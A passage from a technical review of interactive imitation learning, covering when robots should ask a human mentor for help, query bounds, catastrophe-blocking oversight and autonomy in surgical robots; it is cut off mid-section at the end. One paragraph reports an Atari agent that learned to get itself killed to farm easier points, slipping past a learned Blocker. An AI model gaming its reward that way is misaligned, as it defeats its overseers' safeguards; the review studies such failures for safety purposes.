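Zhang and Cho used a car-racing simulator with seven training tracks, three test tracks and up to 40 other cars. The mentor was a program with access to the exact positions of the cars. Before any further training, a driving network trained only to copy recordings completed all its test laps when the safety policy could call the mentor. The mentor drove 7 per cent of the time on an empty road and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of training, the network drove perfectly without the mentor. Ordinary DAgger, which used the same number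 of examples per round but chose them at random, improved more slowly, so it matters which answers the network learns from.

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) object to using one threshold everywhere for how far the learner's action may deviate from the mentor's. A deviation of 0.05 that is harmless on an open road may be fatal beside a wall. Their learner may act only if its average action is close to the mentor's and the networks in its ensemble agree closely with one another. Otherwise the mentor acts until the first step where both conditions hold.

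They compared the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, letting the learner act in the same share of possible states under each. The ensemble condition let it act near states where the mentor had given answers. The other condition also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where it agreed with the mentor by chance. On a simulated running robot, the ensemble condition trained a better learner for the same loss of performance during training, and combining the conditions made training more cautious.

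EnsembleDAgger limits risk but saves little labour, because the mentor has to supply an action at every step, either for comparison or to steer. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on this rule for dynamic systems, notes one benefit, that the robot doesn't have to wait for a person to decide what to do. The rule also assumes that dangerous places will be unfamiliar to the robot, because a careful mentor avoids them. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails at "bottlenecks", where the task requires the mentor to pass close to danger, such as a narrow doorway beside the stairwell.

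### ThriftyDAgger

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a signal for bottlenecks, which is the robot's estimated risk of failing the task if it carries on alone. The robot hands control to the mentor when either this risk or the disagreement in an ensemble is high. The mentor keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to hers and its risk is below the median of earlier states. The condition for handing control back is stricter than the one for handing it over, so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

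The user sets a budget for requests, such as 1 per cent of steps, which fixes the threshold for each signal. The budget counts each handover once, however many steps it lasts. To calculate the mentor's burden, Hoque and colleagues add the switching delay to the average number of actions she takes per handover, then multiply the sum by the number of handovers.

In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. All methods started from 30 demonstrations, which contained 2,687 examples in total. The interactive methods then trained for 10,000 more steps, in episodes of at most 175 steps, while the copying method got additional recordings instead. LazyDAgger is SafeDAgger with a stricter condition for handing back control. In HG-DAgger, a person watches constantly and decides when to take over. The table's middle columns give averages over successful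 training episodes.

| | Handovers per episode | Mentor actions per episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
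| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Both signals were necessary for the best result. But ThriftyDAgger also got about twice as many mentor actions per episode as HG-DAgger, so the experiment doesn't separate better timing from more teaching. With a budget of 1 per cent, the mentor still controlled about 42 per cent of the steps in successful training episodes. By the definition of burden, ThriftyDAgger is easier on her than SafeDAgger only if each switch costs her more than about eight steps' worth of time. (Hoque and colleagues write that all the interactive methods substantially outperformed copying, but SafeDAgger's success rate alone was the same.)

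The second experiment had ten participants, aged 18 to 37, who each looked after three simulated robots for 350 steps per method. Between requests they played a memory game with cards, except with HG-DAgger, which required them to watch the robots all the time. The table gives the average per participant.

| | Handovers | Mentor actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Robot idle time, in steps |
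|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | none | not measured |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

In this experiment, ThriftyDAgger required the least work from participants and completed 80 per cent more tasks than the next best methods. Participants still spent about half their time steering a robot.

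In the third experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of interactive training, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, a difference too small to rank the two methods. Copying never succeeded. With a person available to help, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 attempts, and ThriftyDAgger's mentor supplied only about 2 per cent of the actions.

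### Corrections for larger policies

More recent work applies corrections to policies that already have many skills. This changes when the robot should ask, because such a policy can produce many motions in the same state. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* points out that earlier methods typically check only one of these motions. If it looks bad, the robot calls the mentor, even though its policy might have produced a good one on another try. The robot can avoid the call by first sampling several motions and predicting their outcomes.

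Retraining the large policy on a few corrections could also destroy skills it already has. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* therefore leaves that policy unchanged and trains a *residual policy*, a separate network that adjusts the large policy's actions. *OopsieRecover* (2026) is about learning transferable corrections for vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) learns from people's preferences and focuses on stepping in before the error, which is the only kind of correction that helps when a robot is about to fall down a stairwell.

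### How few questions are enough

None of the triggers described so far comes with a proven limit on the number of questions. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues prove such a limit in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), for a mentor whose answers are noisy. At each junction the technician turns left or right with certain probabilities, and the robot's goal is to do as well as a policy that always takes her more probable turn. The difference between the two probabilities is the *margin*, which is small when the decision is close. It is 0.8 if she turns left 90 per cent of the time and 0.04 if she turns left 52 per cent of the time.

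The robot estimates the mentor's probabilities from her answers so far, and calculates how far its estimate could be from any other model that still fits those answers. In the simplest version, it asks for help when its estimated margin is at most twice that distance. Suppose it estimates 70 per cent for left and 30 per cent for right, a margin of 0.4. If the other models differ from this estimate by at most 0.1, the robot acts alone. If they differ by up to 0.3, it asks.

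Now let the robot make many runs of H steps each, and choose between K models of the technician at each step. Let g be the margin at or below which a decision counts as close, and C the number of close decisions that the best policy would meet over all the runs. Leaving out constants and logarithms of the number of runs,

lost reward ≤ H · C + H² · ln K / g²

questions ≤ H · C + E · H² · ln K / g²

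E is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest series of states in which a learner that knows all the earlier answers can still be wrong about the next one.

With 10 steps per run, 1,024 models, g = 0.5, E = 10 and no close decisions, the robot loses at most about 2,800 units of reward and asks at most about 28,000 questions, however many runs it makes. Over a million runs, it therefore asks at no more than about 0.3 per cent of the junctions. One close decision per thousand runs would add 10,000 to each bound over those million runs. One per run would add 10 million, which is the total number of junctions, so the bounds would be useless.

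The theorem counts close decisions only along the path of the best policy. The guarantee therefore holds even if the technician is unsure what to do in an emergency she would never have got into. Earlier analyses of DAgger assumed she was confident wherever the learner might go. Sekhari and colleagues also construct an environment where a learner with only noisy recordings needs on the order of 2^H of them for runs of H steps, or about a million when H is 20. In a simulated pole-balancing task, their method performed as well as learners that ask at every step, while asking far fewer questions.

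### When no available policy matches the mentor's

Sekhari and colleagues' bounds assume that the correct model of the technician is on the list. Li and Zhang drop this assumption in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) and prove that a learner that picks one policy from its class for each run cannot in general achieve sublinear regret, even compared with the best policy in that class.

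For example, suppose the robot has only two policies, "always left" and "always right", and each run has 10 junctions. The technician would turn left at the first junction. If the robot turns left there, it enters a wing where she would turn right at every junction, and if it turns right, it enters a wing where she would always turn left. So "always left" is wrong at 9 of the 10 junctions, and "always right" is wrong at all 10. But because she would turn either left or right at each junction, one of the two policies would have been right at least half the time on the junctions visited over all the runs. The robot's regret is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per junction, however long it trains.

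Each policy leads the robot to the places where that policy is wrong. Li and Zhang solve this problem by letting the learner draw a new policy from the class at every step. If the robot turns left with probability 5/9 at each junction, it is wrong half the time, and neither fixed policy would have done better on the junctions it visits. Its regret is then zero, but it would still be unsafe near a hospital's stairs, because low regret only means that it does little worse than the best policy in the class, and here both policies are poor.

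### One run without a reset

All these bounds assume that the learner can start again. In DAgger, the technician's answer arrives after the robot has acted, so it teaches the robot to avoid the same fall in the next run. In the kart game, the program put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall. DAgger's bound applies to the network chosen at the end of training and does not limit the number of falls during training.

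A robot that works in the hospital from the first day has one run, and a fall ends it. The number u can then be as large as T, which removes DAgger's advantage over copying. The bounds of Sekhari and colleagues fail in a similar way. The factor H in front of C accounts for losing the rest of a run after one mistake, which is acceptable when there are a million runs of 10 steps. For a single run of 10,000 steps, the bound on lost reward is in the billions, although the robot can lose at most 10,000. Their algorithm also learns a separate model for each step of a run, so in a single run each model is trained on at most one answer.

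SafeDAgger and its successors ask before acting, and Zhang and Cho write that their method lets a network learn "without any catastrophic experience". But this depends on a safety policy that recognizes danger in time, and they give no bound on how often it fails to do so. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has a bound that covers the learning period, but it needs exact distances and far more questions.

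## When the mentor is wrong, overloaded or absent

Most of the guarantees so far compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't ensure that the agent is safe if the mentor isn't. If the technician acts safely at 99.99 per cent of junctions, her chance of avoiding a fall over 10,000 junctions is only about 37 per cent. A robot with zero regret has the same chance, and one with a total regret of 0.05 may have only a 32 per cent chance.

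| Steps on which the mentor acts safely | Chance of no catastrophe in 10,000 steps | Chance in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 37% | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99% | 37% |
| 99.999999% | 99.99% | 99% |

The total regret of the algorithm with the distance test goes to zero as runs get longer, but the mentor's chance of survival falls with every step, so nearly all the remaining risk in a long run comes from the mentor.

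### Habits and slips

If the technician always takes a bad turn at one kind of junction, that turn is part of her policy, and the robot learns it with the rest. A slip is different, because the theory assumes that her policy is fixed. If the robot rules out every policy that contradicts one of her answers, it will permanently rule out her true policy the first time she slips.

The distance test tolerates the mentor's mistakes better. A wrong answer in the store leads the robot to repeat the wrong turn only if the learner also proposes that turn nearby, in which case the test allows it. In the short run of the brightness example, the store holds about 280 answers. If the mentor errs once in 10,000 answers, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one stored answer is wrong.

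A mentor who only blocks actions doesn't need to be as exact. Abel and colleagues showed that she can misjudge the value of every action a little and still block all the very poor ones. Her corrections also don't need to be nearly optimal if the robot learns mainly from the fact that she stepped in. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics paper, describes one such method, RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. Kosoy's agent can also outperform a mentor who often chooses badly, as long as she never enters a trap. But none of these methods helps if she fails to recognize the stairwell.

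### Two patients with the same record

A mentor's answers can look inconsistent because they depend on something the agent can't observe. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) give the example of a physician who decides at each visit whether a patient gets a drug. The agent sees only whether the patient's corticosteroid level is high or low. The physician also knows the patient's mood and wealth, which the agent can't access for privacy reasons. The table gives the chance of good health for patients with a low corticosteroid level.

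| Patient | Without the drug | With the drug | Physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood, wealthy | 20% | 90% | no drug |
| Good mood, poor | 90% | 20% | drug |
| Bad mood, wealthy | 80% | 30% | drug |
| Bad mood, poor | 30% | 80% | no drug |

The four kinds of patient are equally common, so either treatment averages 55 per cent for an agent that sees only the corticosteroid level. More data about that level can't help, because the same record really does call for different treatments. This physician always makes the worse choice and averages 25 per cent. But an agent that hears the choice and does the opposite averages 85 per cent. (With a good physician, it would simply copy the choice.)

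The distance test fails here, as it does when the robot's camera can't detect a wet floor. After a few answers, the store contains both treatments for each level, so every proposal looks familiar and the agent asks the mentor only in random checks.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an agent can stop using human advice without doing worse if the human's decisions depend only on what the agent also observes. Otherwise the advice can remain valuable forever, even to an agent that knows exactly how treatments affect a patient's recorded levels and health. They simulated agents that could consult a physician on a limited share of visits.

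| Visits with advice, at most | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 12,162 |
| 10% | 13,023 |
| 50% | 15,580 |
| 90% | 18,736 |
| All | 19,650 |

Choosing at random earned a reward of 12,147, and the physician alone earned 4,649. The reward rises roughly in proportion to the share of visits with advice, so this agent would lose its gains if it stopped asking. A hospital that wants fewer calls should find out whether its technician relies on anything the robot's sensors don't record. If she does, adding a sensor may reduce calls more than improving the rule for when to ask.

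### One mentor for many agents

Suppose the technician answers calls from a whole fleet of robots. Each robot reaches one junction a minute and calls her at 5 per cent of them, and each call takes 30 seconds. One robot then takes up 1.5 minutes of her time per hour, so 40 robots take up all of it. In a new wing, where robots call at 30 per cent of junctions, six robots occupy her for 54 minutes an hour, and she cannot keep up with a seventh. The wing is unfamiliar to every robot at once, so the calls pile up when the answers matter most.

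Sharing the answers greatly lowers the bounds on both queries and loss. In the brightness example, ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 robots that each learn alone for 10,000 steps make 100,000 queries, and their combined loss is at most 10 L. If they learn as one agent over a total of a million steps, they make about 32,000 queries, and their combined loss is at most 0.03 L. This assumes that every answer reaches all the robots before any of them takes another step.

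*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of dividing a few supervisors among many robots that share one policy and learn from every correction. The paper's own rule helps stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of failing. For an initial period, though, it leaves stuck robots idle, because steering the others teaches the shared policy more. The rule was tested on 100 simulated robots supervised by 10 programs, in two walking tasks and one in which a robot hand turns a cube. In all three tasks, it produced more successes than the alternatives, and it earned up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of supervisor time.

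With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. A person can often push a block in several equally good ways, so the robot can be uncertain which one she would pick even when it doesn't need her help.

The rule's order of priorities, which puts risk last, also depends on the fact that a supervisor could put a failed robot back to work in five steps. If a fall is permanent, a robot about to fall should get help before one that has already fallen.

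Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors switch between robots instantly and always know what is going on. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports that supervising more robots increases an operator's workload and can reduce awareness of the situation, and that more automation may encourage complacency. *HELP* (2026), which is about training robots under supervision, makes switching easier by having one person watch on the floor and reset robots while another steers them remotely. Two people typically supervise twelve robots, or six each, compared with ten per supervisor in the simulation.

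The mentor also has to decide which call to answer first. It seems natural to give each call a score based on its own urgency, but Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that no such score is always best. In their model, each software agent lacks one piece of information and can either ask a person or search for it in old records. Consider three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
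|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

In one example, if only tasks A and B are waiting for the mentor's help, she should answer A first. If task C is waiting too, she should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave her free for C. A policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other had an 18 to 31 per cent lower cost on average than three standard asking rules. The model assumes that the mentor's answers are always correct.

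### Training a program to watch

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much human work it takes to keep a learning agent from ever causing a catastrophe. A person watched every frame of an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action. A network called the Blocker learned from these decisions and then took over from the person.

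The catastrophes chosen for Pong and Space Invaders were easy to recognize, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The agents learned to play well without causing any, whereas agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. That is still the failure rate of the technician who is safe 99.99 per cent of the time, and the chance of getting through 10,000 frames without a death is again about 37 per cent.

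An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than in the second. After 16 million frames, the agent was waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it, and the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The failure apparently came from a few mistakes in the human mentor's labels. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

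They estimate the time a person has to spend watching as

seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and then tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames. If it had tried that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

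A well-behaved agent therefore takes the most human labour to supervise in this way. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take a break until the agent comes near a danger or enters a new region. They add that a rule for calling the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so the labour saved depends on how well the agent detects unfamiliar situations.

### What reward teaches an agent about asking

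An agent can also learn from reward when to ask, but then the reward determines how careful it is. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points for each call to its mentor and 10 points for a fall that a call would have prevented. It should learn to call whenever the risk of a fall is above 1 per cent. But if a fall is really as bad as losing 10,000 points, the robot should call whenever the risk is above one in 100,000. Even with the right penalty, it may never have such a rare fall in training, and so never learn to call.

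The robot will ask too often if its reward leaves out the technician's time. If it shares the mentor with other agents, it also has to account for how long its questions delay them. Wang and colleagues note that policies ignoring this delay tend to ask too much and search too little.

However, an agent may ask often even when the incentive is right. In their model, an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while it waits. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has one extra unit of work.

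*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, for when a robot exploring an area should request help, based on its progress and the outcomes of earlier interventions. In simulation and in studies with real users, the robots explored better with fewer alerts, and their operators had less work. This is encouraging for tasks where asking late wastes time, but a robot can improve on all these measures and still fail to ask for help that would have prevented a fall.

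### No mentor, but a safe way to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor to ask. At each step it sees an input and either *commits*, following a policy it learned earlier, or *abstains*. Abstaining is always safe and earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing is worthwhile at one central input, and it measures how unfamiliar other inputs are by their distance from that one. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the agent can observe that reward only by committing.

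Their first negative result is that an agent that always commits on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, and that committing at distance d earns 1 − Ld. Each of the infinitely many possible distances then adds L to the expected loss. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once have this problem.

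The second result shows that caution isn't always enough. In a run of 1,000 steps, let every input be at distance 1,000, with L = 1. Each time the agent commits, it gets 1 in one possible world and −999 in another. Committing even once loses 999 in the bad world, while never committing gives up 1,000 in the good one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent's expected loss is at least 499.5 whatever it does, as in the Heaven or Hell problem.

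Their algorithm tries things only where a mistake can't ruin the whole run:

1. It abstains if the input is more than about ln T from the centre.
2. It divides the region inside this limit into boxes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of coordinates.
3. It commits in each box by default and keeps an average of the rewards.
4. If the average in a box is clearly negative, even after allowing for noise and for differences within the box, it abstains there from then on.

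For 10,000 steps and n = 1, the region extends to a distance of about 9.2 and has about 400 boxes. One bad try costs at most about 9 L. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step goes to zero as T grows. Up to a constant, the bound on total loss is

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + the expected number of inputs beyond ln T

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. With n = 1, and with L + σ² and the constant set to 1, the first term alone is larger than T until T is above 20 million. At 100 million steps, it is still about 73 per cent of T.

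The trusted region grows with T, so this agent takes more risks when it has a longer run ahead of it. An agent that asks for help has to become more careful instead, because a catastrophe would end its run. Here, a catastrophe is a large loss that a long enough run can make up for. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying inescapable traps instead. The approach also needs an action that is safe everywhere, and even parking is unsafe if the robot blocks a fire door.

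### Finding the cautious action

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that is not told which action is safe. In the first experiment, the agent learns to label handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. An eleventh action, called "help", always gives a reward of 0.25, though nobody answers and the agent learns nothing from it. The researchers then show the agent pictures of clothes or letters, which it has never seen.

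The agent trains many networks to predict rewards and, like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, gives most weight to the unfavourable predictions. It repeatedly draws N networks and improves the policy against the k least favourable. The most cautious version draws 20 and uses only the least favourable one. The networks' predictions vary for the reward from labelling a boot as an 8, but all the networks have learned that asking for help gives a reward of 0.25, so asking looks better in the worst case.

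| Share of pictures for which the agent chose help | Clothes | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer, one picture at a time | about 2% | about 1% |
| Worst 1 of 20, all pictures at once | 29% | at most 6% |
| Worst 1 of 20, one picture at a time | 89% | 68% |

The cautious agent asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time on familiar digits. Most of the letters it labelled looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". The agent was less cautious when it planned for all the pictures together, because the least favourable network was then the worst on average rather than the worst for each picture.

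In another version, help was available only part of the time, and the agent could see whether it was. The cautious agents often asked for help when it was available and never when it wasn't. Without help, they sensibly chose labels with a smaller penalty for being wrong, though nobody had programmed them to do so.

The agent first has to learn that help is reliable. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and used only 1 per cent of the training pictures, the more pessimistic policies were no more cautious than the less pessimistic ones.

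They also tested a simulated car that had seen obstacles only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. The cautious ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. The method assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about rewards. It gives no bound on the number of collisions. If all the networks wrongly predict that an obstacle is harmless, the agent has no reason to slow down.

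## Surgical robots supervised by a surgeon

Surgery seems well suited to an agent that asks for help, because errors can be permanent and a qualified mentor is already in the operating room. But most surgical robots in use today make no decisions that would require help, because the surgeon controls every movement.

### How much the robots do alone

Published scales of surgical autonomy go up to Level 5 and are based on the levels used for self-driving vehicles, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded the autonomy of the 49 surgical robots they found in the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance records for 2015 to 2023.

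| Level | What the robot does | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs whole procedures with little human intervention | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

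The three Level 3 systems mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts bone milling at Level 4, because the robot removes the bone. Whichever level is right, the surgeon approves the milling plan before the robot starts and then supervises. An agent that asks for help would need the surgeon's answers during the operation, about situations the plan didn't cover. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

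### SRT-H

Research systems go further, on animal tissue. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon normally steers from a console, to do part of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to close off and cut two tubes, the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it. It does this in 17 tasks, grasping the gallbladder, then placing three clips on each tube and cutting it, and returning to a starting position after every clip and cut.

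*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident steered the robot through more than 18,000 demonstrations on organs from 34 pigs, about 20 hours in all. They could repeat the demonstrations many times on each organ because they used clips that didn't lock and didn't close the scissors until the last repetition. In some demonstrations they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover.

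SRT-H uses two networks. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary, the upper network processes the five latest camera images every three seconds. It produces the next task in words, a flag for whether a correction is needed, and a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". If the flag is on, the lower network receives the correction; otherwise, it receives the task. It then turns that instruction into about two seconds of movement.

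The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight new gallbladders without human intervention. Eight procedures is a small sample, since a robot that failed in 31 per cent of procedures would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all eight. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon.

In these tests, SRT-H neither asked a surgeon for help nor received corrections from one. Its flag is a signal from one of its networks to the other. It did stop for people to load clips and change tools, but these stops were routine and not caused by doubt. The project page for *SRT-H* also mentions "online language fine-tuning", a training stage named after DAgger, and stresses that a person should be able to correct the robot by speaking to it. Such corrections are interventions, so someone has to be watching and notice the error first.

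The upper network chose the right task 97 per cent of the time and set the flag correctly 95 per cent of the time, but it chose the right kind of correction, out of 18, only 70 per cent of the time. A robot that detects a problem but can't tell how to correct it has a good reason to ask for help. SRT-H did not need to ask because its errors in these tests were reversible. When the clip applier overshot the tube, the upper network could issue another correction three seconds later, whereas a cut through the wrong tube could not be undone.

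The organs came from dead animals, and the conditions were favourable. For the training data, people had already exposed both tubes, a third robot arm held the tissue still, and the camera didn't move. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 per cent of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. One demonstration used red dye in place of blood, which tests whether the robot copes with the colour but not whether it copes with continued bleeding. *SutureBot* (2025) says that the tasks need less dexterity than suturing, and calls complete autonomous suturing an unsolved problem.

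### What a request for help would take

Before a surgical robot asks for help, it has to stop in a way that does no harm, and freezing in place may not be enough. In Hansen and colleagues' work, the assistants released their pull on the gallbladder each time the clip applier went back for a new clip, to protect the tissue. A robot that is stretching tissue should likewise slacken its pull while it waits for an answer. If it is pressing on a bleeding vessel, it should keep pressing, and if it is cutting with electric current, it should switch the current off. The robot therefore has to identify the stage of the operation to pause safely.

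The surgeon then has to understand the situation quickly. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons at a console tend to pay little attention to the rest of the room, and can't clearly see the patient, the robot's arms or the team. As a result, the arms often collide. A surgeon who is doing something else when the robot asks for help knows even less about what is happening.

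Few experiments have studied the moment when a surgeon takes over from a robot. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* used a da Vinci console, but its 15 participants were drivers taking over a simulated car. An alarm was true in some trials and false in others, and sometimes a car approached in the other lane. The study measured awareness using the drivers' answers to questions while the simulation was frozen, their own ratings and how well they drove. The same design would work for surgery with a simulated abdomen.

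The surgeon also needs a quick way to answer the robot. Speech works well for correcting a misplaced clip applier. Pointing may be better for showing a location, and in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) the surgeon indicates which piece of bowel the robot should grasp. If the patient is bleeding, she will probably want to take the controls, so the handover from the robot must work.

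### Alarms and handovers

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes a robot that runs an ensemble of policies and automatically returns control to the surgeon when disagreement among them suggests an unfamiliar situation. Most earlier systems switched control at fixed points in the task. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports tests with people in which a physical da Vinci robot handling soft tissue asked for help when it was uncertain.

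Disagreement missed most failures in a later comparison. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a network on successful demonstrations to learn how the camera image normally changes after a given series of movements. Their method raises an alarm when the actual change differs too much from the normal one. They recorded 320 failures and 80 successes in four tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue.

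| Method | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Image changes, camera on the instrument | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Image changes, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |

When simulated blood covered part of the view, the image method raised an alarm in all 40 runs, while the method based on disagreement among the policies did so in only 3. Huang and colleagues adapted the disagreement method from earlier work, so other versions might do better. The image method detected 88 per cent of naturally arising failures with the instrument camera, compared with 99 per cent of those the researchers had induced.

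They set the threshold by conformal prediction, but the guarantee differs from KnowNo's. The threshold is the highest score in 19 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its chance of a higher score is at most 1 in 20. This limits false alarms but does not limit missed failures. Over a procedure of 17 tasks, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent per task would interrupt about a third of otherwise successful operations, if the tasks were independent.

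The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, and 3.4 seconds after when an object started in an unusual place. That may be early enough to deal with a slipping needle, but it is too late to prevent a cut. Huang and colleagues leave recovery after the alarm to future work.

A safety filter instead changes the action without asking anyone. The filter in *SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) alters a policy's movements as little as possible to keep the instruments out of no-go zones, allowing for uncertainty about how the instruments will move. The zones cover only hazards that someone foresaw, but the filter could make a pause safer.

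### Appendix removal in live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a policy on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix in four live rabbits with hand-held instruments. Two robot arms then attempted the operation on four other rabbits and completed it in three, with the policy in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, an arm was in an awkward posture at the handover, so an automatic limit on its joints stopped the robot, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

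The surgeon placed the instruments, compared their positions with those in the demonstrations, and then handed over control. In two of the three successful operations, only four of the six readings were within the demonstrated range. A rule requiring all six to be in range would have kept the robot from starting, but she let it proceed both times. Two successes are too few to show that the range was too narrow.

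The surgeon could take back control at any time, and she also pressed keys to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The robot was supposed to identify the phase from the video, but its estimate agreed with hers on only 24.6 per cent of the steps. It therefore depended on her for information throughout, although it never chose to ask for it.

### Similar images and similar risk

The distance test relies on local generalization, which often fails for camera images of surgery. Hansen and colleagues' protocol requires three clips on a tube before the cut. Images with two clips and three clips differ only in a small patch, but the robot should use scissors only when there are three. The rabbit robot had the same difficulty with time, since it used only the last 0.2 seconds of observations and couldn't infer the phase from them. In simulation, 81 per cent of runs reached the tissue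 safely and closed on it when the correct phase was supplied, compared with 25 per cent when the phase was estimated from video.

Adding the clip count or the phase to the state would separate these cases, as the extra number did for the 3 mm spot. Surgeons do something similar when they clear away tissue until both the duct and the artery are visible. The assumption is safest where a poor action does little damage, as when a robot moves the camera, because the surgeon can see a bad view immediately and ask for a better one. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports a system that controlled the camera through whole operations in vivo, with a lower workload and better views than with a human assistant.

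Researchers could test the assumption before the robot touches a patient. They would pair recorded moments that the robot rates as similar and ask surgeons, without telling them the rating, how much harm the action taken in one moment would do in the other. Even one pair that the robot rates as nearly identical, but in which the action would do far more harm in one moment than in the other, would show that the measure of similarity is unsafe. Thousands of pairs without such a difference would be encouraging, but could not prove that no unsafe pair exists.

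### Waiting while the patient bleeds

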